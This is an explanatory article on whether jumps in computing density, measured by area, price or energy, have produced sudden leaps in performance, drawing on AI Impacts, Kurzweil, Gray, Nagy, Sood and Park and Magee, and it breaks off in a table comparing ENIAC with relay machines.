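# Jumps in computing density and whether they produce sudden leaps in performance

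## What computing density is and how a jump is measured

Computing density is the amount of computing capacity per unit of a scarce resource, such as space, money or energy. Since the 1940s, computer builders have moved from vacuum tubes to single transistors and then to chips that hold billions of them, while storage has gone from punched cards to magnetic disks to flash memory. Each new technology eventually gave more capacity than the last for the same space, money or energy. It is hard to tell whether these changes were sudden leaps, as popular histories tend to suggest, or only kept a steady trend going, and the answer depends largely on what is measured.

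Engineers measure density by area as either transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre of chip, or areal density, the number of bits per square inch of disk surface. Density by volume is capacity per litre of machine, which matters where space is limited, as in phones and server rooms. Density by money, usually called price-performance, is the number of operations per second that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Density by energy, or energy efficiency, is the number of operations per joule, which is equivalent to operations per second per watt. These measures often rise together because smaller transistors take up less room and tend to need less power. But one can rise without the others, so a claim that density jumped means little without a unit.

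Performance, meaning how fast or how well a machine does the job its owner bought it for, can lag far behind density. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (Butler, Mount and Hildreth, 2013), a planning document for particle physics, charted what a million dollars had bought in disk space, processors and network links over three decades of experiments. Processor power per dollar doubled about every 1.3 years, a pace that gives a gain of some 40,000-fold in twenty years, and disk capacity per dollar grew almost as fast. Yet the number of disk accesses the same money bought, which limits how often scattered pieces of data can be fetched, hardly changed over two decades, because it depends almost entirely on how fast the platters spin, and that speed stayed the same.

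So the question about leaps splits in two. Does density ever jump? And when it does, does performance follow?

### Steady growth, S-curves and jumps

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year. At 5% a year it doubles in about 14 years, and at 55% in about 19 months. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier growth combined, so on an ordinary chart the latest machine always seems to have jumped far ahead of earlier ones. Analysts therefore plot such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage increases take up equal heights. On that scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and a real jump is an upward break in it.

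A single technology seldom improves at a steady rate for long. Growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling, which gives an S-curve (the usual formula is the logistic). Suppose that technology A stores 1 unit per dollar in its first year, and then 2, 4, 8, 12, 14 and 15. Technology B comes out in year four, when A stores 8 units per dollar. B stores only 1, but it triples every year, to 3, 9 and 27. The envelope is the curve traced by the best technology available at each date, here 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 14 and 27. When B overtakes A in year seven, the envelope slightly less than doubles, so the step is no larger than A's early ones. A series of S-curves can therefore produce a nearly steady trend.

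If B goes on tripling after year seven, the envelope's growth rate rises from 100% to 200% a year. This is a change of pace, meaning a lasting change in the growth rate without a sudden rise in level. A jump is a sudden rise in level, well above what the past trend predicted for that date. B would have produced a jump if its makers had held it back for three more years and then released it at 729 units per dollar, compared with A's 15. A forecaster can still reasonably use the old growth rate after a jump alone, but not after a change of pace.

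### Years ahead

The size of a jump has a natural unit, the year. AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), asked of each new record how many years early it had arrived. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how artificial intelligence may develop, and it wanted to know how often technologies of any sort lurch forward. For a trend that grows exponentially, the calculation is:

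years ahead = ln(new record / old record) / ln(1 + yearly growth) − years elapsed

The fraction is the time the old trend would have needed to make the same improvement, and the subtraction removes the time that actually passed. Suppose a trend has been growing at 55% a year, and a machine beats the last record by a factor of 20 after three years. The old trend would have needed 6.8 years for that, so the machine is 3.8 years ahead. If a trend adds a fixed amount each year, division replaces the logarithms. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a record of 600 units, progress of two units a year, and a new record of 800 units after five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the new record is 95 years ahead. Because of the subtraction, a field that makes no progress for a century and then returns to its old trend in a single advance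 scores zero.

The result depends heavily on how fast the trend was already moving.

| Gain, all at once | Years ahead on a trend of 5% a year | Years ahead on a trend of 55% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 14 | 1.6 |
| 10-fold | 47 | 5 |
| 80-fold | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 142 | 16 |

The 55% is the economist William Nordhaus's average for annual growth in computing power per dollar since 1940, as AI Impacts reports it in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). AI Impacts counts jumps equal to at least ten years of progress on the existing trend, and calls them large if they equal at least a hundred. On the 5% trend, a ten-year jump requires a 1.6-fold gain and a hundred-year jump requires about 130-fold. On the 55% trend, the required gains are 80-fold and about 10^19-fold. No new computer could realistically have made a hundred-year jump of that size, because it is larger than computing's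 total gain over its first seven decades. In a dataset by Muehlhauser and Rieber that AI Impacts cites, processing power per dollar rose by 14.2 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the 74 years to 2014.

A doubling represents more years of progress when the trend is slow. The main span of the George Washington Bridge in New York was "virtually double" that of its largest predecessor, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge*, and AI Impacts puts the bridge more than a century ahead of its time. Computing power per dollar, by contrast, doubles in 19 months at Nordhaus's rate.

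Uncertainty about the growth rate also makes the result uncertain. According to figures in AI Impacts' survey of computing costs, floating-point operations per second per dollar (a common yardstick for scientific and AI work) grew tenfold every 7.7 years over the long run, but only every 10 to 16 years on data from about 2011 to 2017. The same tenfold leap would be about five years ahead at Nordhaus's rate and 10 to 16 years ahead on the later trend, where it would pass the threshold. For computing, it seems wiser to quote the factor alongside the years, because a sudden tenfold gain is a large event for anyone who runs a data centre, whatever the previous trend.

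The measure also fails when a quantity starts at zero. AI Impacts points out in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that any quantity rising from zero makes infinitely many years of progress in one step. The number of transistors per computer did this when the first transistor machine appeared, and would have done so even if that machine had been slower than the vacuum-tube machines of the time.

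### What AI Impacts found

Researchers at AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from acquaintances, questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, and a bounty on their website. They then looked for historical data on these, which gave them 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. At each data point, they fitted a trend to the earlier data, normally a straight line or an exponential, and used its average rate of progress to work out how many years ahead of the trend the new point was. Finally, a researcher judged whether the point was a clear departure from the trend or whether the earlier data were too sparse or noisy to expect it to fall on a line. They call the clear departures "robust".

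*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 jumps of more than ten years, of which 39 exceeded a century. Only 20 of the 88 were clear departures from the earlier trend, and 14 of those 20 also exceeded a century. Ten events account for the 14, since one event can produce more than one jump. They are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor that worked at a far higher temperature than earlier materials.

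Progress was smooth in some areas close to computing. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in telecommunications performance or in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The chess ratings rose so regularly that a point four years ahead of trend in 2008 caught Grace's eye. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that made neural networks famous in 2012, was not more than ten years ahead of trend either, though there were only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with.

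Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of more than a century of progress, but AI Impacts picked its trends because they looked likely to jump, and it offers its rates only as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some series also cover short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The study provides a way to measure jumps and some comparisons, but its list of completed cases has no series for the price or density of computing hardware, so it doesn't show what happened when transistors replaced tubes. Even if it had included one, its century threshold would have caught no jumps in a trend as fast as computing's.

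AI Impacts sorted its measures into features, which are good to have but are not the main purpose, and stand-ins for overall performance or value. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six trends in how well a product did its job averaged 0.3. Density looks more like a feature, because people buy computers for their performance rather than their transistors per square millimetre. If the pattern held for computing, density would jump more readily than performance. Six trends are weak evidence, though, and AI Impacts' eight technical features, which include light intensity and particle energy, averaged only one jump each.

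Grace also found that the growth rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a jump. The peak brightness of artificial light grew about half a percent a year until argon flashes arrived in 1943, then grew an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the record-setting ceramic superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Growth in the land speed record also accelerated, but without much of a jump. The record rose by 1.8 miles an hour each year before jet-propelled cars and by 164 afterwards, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the long-run trend.

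Grace calls the link between jumps and new growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. The method may create part of that link. AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third point of a faster run, so it measures the first fast steps against the old, slower rate. Those steps can easily count as jumps even when only the growth rate has changed.

The first non-stop Atlantic flight suggests how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump in performance. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead to count as a jump. But early aeroplanes lacked the range, so liners kept the crossing record while aeroplanes got faster. When a modified bomber finally had the range in 1919, it crossed about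 four times faster than any liner. A computing device could follow the same course if some threshold, such as reliability or cost, kept it out of real machines while it improved in the laboratory, as is the case for technology B at 729 units per dollar.

### How data can fake a jump

A missing data point looks just like a leap. AI Impacts' figures for cotton gins contain two apparent jumps of over a thousand years each, in 1747 and 1788, and the researchers suspect that both come from their own ignorance of earlier machines. Optical fibre is a closer case. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a published chart of the main communication systems since 1840, which scores each by its data rate multiplied by the distance it can cover. On an exponential trend, fibre comes out 27 years ahead. But the chart leaves out the minor improvements, and there were probably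 better copper cables and worse fibres than the ones it includes. With those in place, AI Impacts reckons, the gain at the changeover was no more than about twofold, or six years. (A note from 2023 warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks unlikely to change the conclusion.)

The choice of curve can distort the measurement as much. The growth rate in that same chart has been rising, and fibre is not a jump when measured against a curve that allows for this. The effect is more extreme for the *Great Eastern*, a ship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier one. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but warships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards the vertical, and against that curve it was 11 or 13 years ahead.

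Noise is a particular problem in computer price data. Grace (2017), estimating how much cheaper computing had become over the preceding few years, noted that half an order of magnitude of progress could be lost in the noise. She supposed that points accurate only to within three orders of magnitude are good enough for long-run charts, because the whole trend spans ten or fifteen. At a rate of 55% a year, an error of three orders of magnitude equals 16 years of progress, so it could create the appearance of a jump or hide a real one.

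The size of a jump also depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts could not establish that they were any progress in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph was far faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks graphics processors, the chips on which most AI now runs, by their speed with 32-bit numbers, and notes that newer chips often support faster, less precise formats. Comparing a new chip's speed in one of those formats with an old chip's 32-bit speed would therefore overstate the hardware gain. The unit also matters when measuring the price of running AI models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower fall in prices than some earlier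 work, partly because it counts the cost of achieving a given benchmark result rather than the cost per token, the fragment of text by which providers charge. Recent models can be cheaper per token but cost more overall because they use more tokens.

Markets can also produce a break without new technology. In Butler and colleagues' chart, the line for long-haul network links has what they call a major discontinuity, which they attribute to deregulation and the end of the monopolies held by Europe's PTTs, the state post and telephone companies. The physicists' million dollars suddenly bought much more bandwidth because sellers had to compete. Butler and colleagues give this explanation in one line beside a chart of selected purchases and don't test it against others. It fits AI Impacts' finding that the total data rate of transatlantic cables had no jump of more than ten years between 1956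 and 2018. The rate grew faster from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for a long time, which AI Impacts guesses was due to the dot-com boom and its aftermath. Price-performance is the density buyers care about most, but it reflects profit margins and gluts as well as engineering. When a price leaps, it helps to check whether a physical density, by area or by energy, moved at the same date.

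## How successive technologies add up to a trend

On a logarithmic chart, a century of progress in computing looks like one long climb, even though mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes and single transistors each ran into limits along the way. The best-known explanation is that their S-curves merge into a smooth exponential. A rival account, from marketing research, is that technologies improve in sudden steps separated by flat periods. Some engineers who compile long series of performance data doubt that anyone has shown a jump in performance. These views conflict less than they seem to, because small, frequent steps are hard to tell from a straight line. Whether a jump is visible depends largely on how many data points there are around each changeover.

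### Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's charts

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) plotted 49 famous calculators and computers by how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that when one nears its limit, engineers move to another and growth continues. He counts at least four such changes and expects more, so he thinks computing would keep growing after the end of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip).

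He also noticed that the line on his chart bent upwards. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He explains this by assuming that computing power per dollar is proportional to accumulated knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power in use. These assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, which he calls double exponential growth. (The formula he prints at the end has the square of time in its exponent, which would grow more slowly, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.) His equations include no ceilings or changeovers, so he implicitly assumes that a successor will be ready whenever one is needed, which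 is a large part of what needs explaining.

The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson (2024) has kept the chart up to date in *the moores law update for 128 years*. His version shows a 10^21-fold gain in computation per dollar, averaging about 46% a year. The leading technology has continued to change within the era of integrated circuits. Intel's general-purpose processors lost the lead about 15 years before he wrote to Nvidia's graphics processors, which are now giving way to chips designed for neural networks. He recommends that businesses plan on another 20 years of the same trend.

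The long-run growth is real, but jumps are hard to see on the charts. Each mark on Jurvetson's vertical axis is 100 times the one below it, so a sudden tenfold gain would take up half a division, about the same as the ordinary scatter between machines. He plots only the leaders and leaves out thousands of slower machines, including everything from Intel in the last 15 years, so a new technology appears only once it leads, without its weaker early years. Among the latest points, Nvidia's Hopper design sits higher partly because it uses 8-bit arithmetic, and the dot at the top right is a prediction for 2026 rather than a measurement. It shows what a chip from the company Mythic might do if its makers moved it from an old 40-nanometre process to a newer one.

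### The arithmetic of stacked curves

S-curves merge into an exponential only under certain conditions, which a simple model can show. Suppose that a new technology reaches the midpoint of its growth every T years, and that its ceiling is R times as high as the last one's. Suppose also that they all follow logistic curves with the same growth constant r, so that a young technology grows by a factor of e^r each year. The total of all the curves is:

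total at time t = sum over k of R^k / (1 + e^(−r(t − kT)))

Here k numbers the technologies in order. After T years, each technology has reached the stage that its predecessor had reached at the start, with a ceiling R times as high, so the total has grown by a factor of exactly R. The long-run growth rate is therefore ln(R)/T, and r affects only how evenly the growth is spread over those T years. However, r must be larger than ln(R)/T, because a new technology that grew no faster than the trend would never catch up with it.

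With R = 10 and T = 8, ln(R)/T is 0.29, which means growth of 33% a year. The table shows the total for a growth constant slightly above 0.29 and for one well above it, with year 0 set to 1. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Year | Steady growth of 33% a year | r = 0.4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 5.62 | 5.62 | 2.11 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

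When r is 0.4, a technology takes 11 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. A new one arrives every eight years, so the climbs overlap and the total stays within about 1% of a steady exponential. When r is 2, the same climb takes 2.2 years. The technology then stays at its ceiling until the next one is large enough to matter, so the total hardly moves from year 2 to year 5 and then grows almost eightfold between years 6 and 9. Smooth growth over a century therefore requires technologies that mature slowly compared with the time between them. Technologies that mature quickly would give the same average growth rate, but in visible steps.

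Even if density stays flat between steps and rises by a factor of R every T years, a step does not easily count as a jump when measured in years ahead of the trend. Each step equals T years of progress at the long-run rate, so a tenfold step every eight years could put density at most eight years ahead, which is less than AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The lead would usually be much smaller, because the step mostly makes up for the flat years before it.

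The r = 0.4 column somewhat favors the smooth account. At year 0, about a fifth of the total comes from technologies at least two places later in the sequence, which in a real industry nobody may have invented yet. Kurzweil and Jurvetson also plot the best machine at each date, whereas the model adds all the technologies together. If only the best technology counts, the level still doesn't jump at a changeover, because the old and new technologies are by definition equal at that moment. But growth falls to about 17% a year just before the changeover and rises to about 46% just after. The envelope then looks like a row of shallow scallops, which would be hard to see on a chart with few points.

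The same formula can describe what happens inside a single technology. Burg and Ausubel, for example, divide the growth of transistor density on chips into six waves.

### Growth that speeds up

In the formula, the long-run rate rises if each ceiling is further above the last or if successors arrive more often. If each ceiling were ten times the last, Kurzweil's three doubling times would mean a new technology every 10 years at first, then every 6.6 years, then every 3.3.

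In *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) described the trend as a few separate growth rates rather than the steadily bending curve that Kurzweil saw. He multiplied operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, then divided by the price of a system over three years. Between 1890 and 1960, before transistors took over, this measure doubled every seven years, or grew about 10% a year. With discrete electronics (single transistors and similar parts), it doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, or grew 35% a year. Since 1985, with many transistors on each chip, it had doubled every year. If this is right, the major changes in computing technology altered the pace of progress, and a forecaster in 1960 who assumed the old rate would continue would have been badly wrong, even if no single machine was a surprise.

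Gray says only that there appear to be three growth curves, and the exact rates are uncertain. From 1910 to 1950, Kurzweil's doubling every three years gives about a 10,000-fold gain, while Gray's doubling every seven years gives about 50-fold. They define performance slightly differently, but hardly by enough to explain a factor of 200, so the pace before transistors is still in doubt. The last rate may also not be due to hardware alone. Later in the same lecture, Gray attributes the yearly doubling since 1985 to improvements of 60% a year in hardware and 40% in software. At 60% a year, hardware performance alone would double about every 18 months.

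Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the acceleration statistically. They used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had collected in 2006: storage per unit of volume, data transmission rate and calculations per second, and the same three in relation to cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage series run from punched cards to optical disks, and the calculation series from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms, which assumes a constant growth rate. Like them, Nagy and colleagues kept only the record-setting points, but they fitted a more flexible curve:

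y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year. The estimated λ was negative by a statistically significant margin in all six series, so all six had grown faster than exponentially. The fitted curves reach infinity at a finite date, which no physical quantity can do, so growth of this kind would eventually have to stop. The estimated dates were too uncertain to be meaningful.

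Nagy and colleagues found it easier to establish that growth sped up than how it did. They also tried two exponentials joined at a breakpoint, much like two of Gray's lines, and Kurzweil's double exponential. The two-piece curve scored better than a single exponential in all six series. It also scored better than the curve with a shrinking doubling time in five of them, but by margins too small to show which was right. They don't treat the breakpoints as technological revolutions, and they quote an earlier warning from Jurvetson that anyone who picks the segments by hand can use the data to support any story they like. They therefore estimated the breakpoint from the data.

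Acceleration isn't the norm across technologies. In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) compared information and energy technologies and found that information technologies progressed faster. They attribute the difference to engineers' ability to break information systems into parts and improve each one independently, while the parts of an energy system have to develop together. That might also help explain why engineers so regularly found successors to existing computing technologies, though Koh and Magee don't test that idea.

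More recent figures don't support a continued acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar*, the performance per dollar of the AI chips customers bought rose about 49% a year after inflation from early 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate it doubles every 21 months, which is slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil and Gray reported around 2000 and looks like the average rate of the last century. Kurzweil had forecast that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by about 2023. On Epoch AI's figures, it bought roughly a tenth of that at the end of 2025, even if each bit-operation counts as a whole calculation. Epoch AI averages over all the chips bought in a quarter, so the best chip would come closer to the forecast.

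### Steps and waits

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) question whether any smooth curve is the right description. Their model, Step And Wait, treats a technology's performance as a flat line interrupted by upward steps. A step is any improvement, however small, in the best product on sale. The model predicts how long the next wait will be and how large a step will follow.

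Both predictions combine a technology's own record with the record of all the others. In the simplest version, the expected wait is:

next wait = K × (c + sum of past waits) / (K × n + a − 1)

where n is the number of steps so far, and the constants K, a and c come from fitting the model to the whole set of technologies. For a brand-new technology n is zero, and the formula gives the wait that is typical of technologies in general. As steps accumulate, the answer moves towards the technology's own average. Step sizes follow a matching formula. The fuller version adjusts both for the year in which the technology appeared, its order of entry into the market, the number of competitors, and its past steps and waits. Recent technologies had larger steps and shorter waits. More competitors went with smaller steps and longer waits, which is not what one would expect if competition mainly spurred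 breakthroughs.

The data cover lighting, printers, monitors, storage, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, Sood and colleagues recorded the best commercial product on the measure that mattered most in that market, such as bytes per square inch for storage. This gave them 25 usable technologies and 804 technology-years. They held back the last five years of each series, up to 2009, and tested how well nine methods predicted them. The methods included Step And Wait, an exponential curve representing Moore's law and Kryder's law (its equivalent for disk density), and three S-curves, the logistic, Bass and Gompertz models. Two other models allowed irregular steps. The Gupta model came from research on how long shoppers wait between purchases and how much they buy, while Tobit II estimates the probability of a step and then its size. The last two methods were a linear regression and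 a forecast of no change. The comparison was reasonably fair because Sood and colleagues rebuilt the smooth curves so that they could also be fitted using data from all the technologies at once, as an appendix explains.

Error here is the average gap between the predicted and actual logarithm of performance, so an error of 0.20 means that a typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.22. Without the extra adjustments, Step And Wait had a median error of 0.20 across technologies, compared with 0.27 for the logistic and 0.45 for the exponential. With the adjustments, its error fell to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30. Step And Wait ranked first or tied for first for 10 of the 25 technologies.

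This success is harder to interpret because the no-change forecast also did well. Its median error was 0.24, lower than that of every rival without adjustments except Step And Wait. Many of these technologies therefore barely improved over five years, and a model with built-in waits scores well by predicting little change. That accuracy is useful to a manager choosing between technologies, but it is weaker evidence that progress comes in leaps.

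For computer storage, the results are mixed.

| Storage technology | Average step | Average wait (years) | Error of Step And Wait | Error of the exponential | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 1.4-fold | 1.25 | 0.26 | 0.32 | Tobit II, 0.23 |
| Optical | 3.6-fold | 10.8 | 0.00 | 0.22 | Gompertz, 0.00 |
| Magneto-optical | 2.4-fold | 4.5 | 1.61 | 1.30 | Tobit II, 0.88 |
| Holographic | 2.2-fold | 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.28 | Logistic, 0.12 |
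| Semiconductor | 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 0.86 | 0.78 | Logistic, 0.65 |

Step And Wait beat the exponential for magnetic and optical storage but did worse for the other three. Its perfect score for optical storage probably means that density did not change in the test years, since the model predicts waits of more than a decade. Its prediction for magneto-optical storage was off by a factor of five. The semiconductor and holographic series begin only in 2002 in this dataset, so the model had about three years of data on each and must have relied mostly on other technologies. Sood and colleagues' claim that Moore's and Kryder's laws don't fit everything is better supported. Over the period they studied, magnetic storage density doubled every 28 months, compared with every 13 months under Kryder's law.

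The staircase also comes partly from how Sood and colleagues built the series. Companies release products on particular days, so a record of the best product on sale always consists of flat stretches and steps, even if progress in the laboratory is gradual. They also assume that there are no small improvements between steps, and suggest relaxing this assumption in future work. Their long-run growth rate is the average step divided by the average wait, so an average step after an average wait brings the technology back to its trend but not ahead of it. A buyer of optical disks would notice a 3.6-fold gain after 11 years without improvement, but a forecaster who knew the long-run rate would not have to change it.

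### Rosenthal's objections

In *Moore, Kryder vs. SAW* (2013), David Rosenthal, who studies the cost of storing digital records for decades, considered giving up his smooth model of disk prices but decided to keep it. The line for magnetic disks in Sood and colleagues' chart is nearly straight from 1971 to 2009. Disks also have the shortest average wait in the study and some of the smallest steps, so the step-and-wait model and a smooth curve should give similar results. The estimates support his decision. The step-and-wait model gives disks a long-run growth rate of 0.28 a year on the logarithmic scale, and the exponential gives 0.31. (Rosenthal swaps these two figures, which doesn't affect the argument.) The forecast errors, 0.26 and 0.32, are also close.

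Rosenthal also objects that Sood and colleagues measure bytes per square inch, whereas archives care about bytes per dollar. He cites a colleague's estimate that rising areal density explains about three-quarters of the fall in price per gigabyte. More importantly, a new generation of disks usually costs more per byte when it first goes on sale, then gets cheaper over the following years. In April 2013, the cheapest of the new 4-terabyte drives at the electronics chain Fry's cost 6.7 cents per gigabyte, compared with 4.3 cents for the cheapest 3-terabyte drive and 5 cents for the cheapest 2-terabyte drive.

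These are one shop's prices on one day, so they can't show that prices fell smoothly over time. They do show how a step in capacity can come to market without any step in price-performance. Rosenthal also concedes that the data end before the floods in Thailand and the industry's trouble with its next recording method, both of which disrupted the trend. A smooth curve would not have predicted those disruptions either. So he has a good case against using the step-and-wait model for disk prices up to 2009, but a weaker one for expecting any smooth trend to continue.

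### Why successors often start out worse

Disks are typical in this respect. The makers of a mature product have spent years refining it and have solved most of the problems of manufacturing it. A new technology may eventually perform much better, but its early versions have faults that nobody has yet learned to fix. Sood and colleagues note that inkjet printers had the lowest resolution of any printing technology when they appeared. They became dominant through many small improvements.

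People buy the inferior product because it offers something else. Liquid-crystal monitors were compact, while makers of the older cathode-ray tubes competed mainly on resolution. Early buyers pay for further development, and the new technology improves until it can compete on the main measure. The older one keeps improving too. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes on resolution in 1996, but tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes during that time.

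When a new technology starts out worse than the incumbent and improves in public, buyers see only a change in the growth rate when it takes the lead, and even that may be hard to notice if the lead changes several times. They can see a sudden jump if the technology cannot be used until it passes some threshold and is already far ahead by then. Aeroplanes, for example, were already much faster than ships by the time they had enough range to cross the Atlantic. Sood and colleagues would miss any progress made before such a technology came into use, because they record only commercial products.

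### Whether anyone has shown a jump

*Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (Park and Magee, 2016) challenges the idea of leaps most directly. Christopher Magee also collected the long series with Koh. Management scholars had often defined a discontinuity as a dramatic improvement in price or performance, and cited examples from cement, glass, airlines and microcomputers. One definition required performance to improve five- to tenfold. Park and Magee object that gains of that size are unsurprising in a fast-moving field if intermediate data points are missing. They conclude that no known results demonstrate a statistically reliable discontinuity in performance.

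The arithmetic supports them. A field that grows at an annual rate g multiplies by (1 + g)^n over a gap of n years. The table shows how long the gap must be for perfectly steady growth to meet the five- or tenfold definition.

| Growth rate | Gap that looks like a 5-fold jump | Gap that looks like a 10-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 33 years | 47 years |
| 55% a year | 3.7 years | 5.3 years |
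| 100% a year | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |

Comparing a computer with a well-known predecessor from four or five years before is enough to make several advances look like one leap, and most popular accounts do something like this. A historian of bridges would have to overlook a generation of engineering to make the same mistake. The charts of record-holders are also open to this error. If they leave out a record, the next one looks like a bigger advance than it was, though leaving out slow machines does no harm.

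Park and Magee use the word "discontinuity" only for breaks in knowledge, which they look for in patent citation networks. Their best measure combines how many separate lines of earlier work meet in a patent and how much of its knowledge persists in later ones. In magnetic storage, the patents behind a well-known type of disk-reading sensor ranked near the top on this measure. An invention can therefore be radical for engineers without producing a visible break in what the product does, and this seems to describe much of computing's history.

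Their conclusion is about the quality of the evidence and doesn't rule out jumps. It also predates AI Impacts' survey, which found some jumps, such as the one from nuclear weapons, that are too large for gaps in the data to explain. But the survey did not cover computing hardware, so the objection still applies there.

Nor do the statistical studies of computing fill the gap. When Nagy and colleagues fitted two exponentials to each series, they required the pieces to meet at the breakpoint. Their model can therefore detect a change of pace, but it has no way of registering a jump. A test for jumps would need one more term:

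log y = α + βt, before the changeover

log y = α + βt + γ(t − τ) + δ, after it

where τ is the date of the changeover, γ is the change in growth rate and δ is the sudden rise in level. Nagy and colleagues in effect set δ to zero. A straight line through the whole series, like Koh and Magee's, sets both γ and δ to zero.

Estimating δ with any confidence requires several machines of the old and new kinds from around the same date, and the scatter between similar machines must be small compared with the suspected jump. The dates must be close because, at 55% growth a year, two records three years apart differ by a factor of 3.7 even without a new technology. These conditions are hard to meet for the early decades of electronic computing, which have only a few machines a year and uncertain prices.

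## From relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, 1940–1980

The change from relays to vacuum tubes in the 1940s is the most likely place to find a jump in the history of computers. A tube switched about a thousand times faster than a relay, and for a few years engineers built large machines of both kinds, so the two can be compared almost side by side. The later changes to transistors and integrated circuits are much harder to see in the record of cost and speed.

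### How relays and tubes switch

In a relay, current through a coil creates a magnetic field that pulls a small iron lever, which closes a pair of metal contacts. The lever has weight and must cross a gap, which takes about a hundredth of a second, according to lecture slides by Tam of the University of Calgary, who cites Williams's *A History of Computing Technology*.

In a vacuum tube, a heated electrode gives off electrons, and a positively charged plate draws them across the vacuum. A negative voltage on a wire grid between the two repels the electrons and stops the current. Because the tube has no moving parts, it can switch in microseconds or less.

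ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, ran at about 100,000 pulses a second, or one every 10 microseconds. It added two numbers in 200 microseconds, or 20 pulses. The Harvard Mark II, a relay machine, took 0.125 seconds, or about 12 relay movements. ENIAC used more steps per addition, so its speed advantage came entirely from its faster switches.

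### ENIAC and the relay machines

The figures for ENIAC's speed, size and power come from Weik's *A Survey of Domestic Electronic Digital Computing Systems* (1955), an Army report. The prices come from the appendix to a draft of Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2002), which covers 187 devices.

| | Harvard Mark I | Bell Model V | Harvard Mark II | ENIAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First used | 1944 | 1946 | 1948 | 1946 |
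| Main switches | 3,304 relays, plus rotating parts | 5,000 relays in each of two computers | 13,000 relays | 17,468 tubes |
| Additions per second | 3 | – | 8 | 5,000 |
| Multiplications per second | 0.17 | 1.25 (each computer) | 1.3 | 357 |
| Price at the time | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $487,000 |

Sources disagree on some of these figures. Columbia University's *The IBM Automatic Sequence Controlled Calculator* gives one second for a multiplication on the Mark I, but the University of Bristol gives about six, which agrees with Nordhaus. For the Mark II, Nordhaus lists four multiplications a second, but Tam's figure of 0.75 seconds per multiplication implies only a third as many. Weik puts ENIAC's cost at about $750,000, which would cut its gains per dollar by a third.

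The Bell Model V is the best machine to compare with ENIAC on floor space. Its two installations took up 1,150 and 1,600 square feet, according to the Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953), and ENIAC took up 1,800. These areas are rough, because some owners reported the whole room and others only the floor area under the circuits.

Power is harder to compare. ENIAC drew 174 kilowatts. The Office of Naval Research lists about 5 kilowatts for BARK, a Swedish machine with about 7,500 relays. If the Mark II used the same power per relay, it would have drawn about 9 kilowatts.

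| ENIAC's gain | Additions | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
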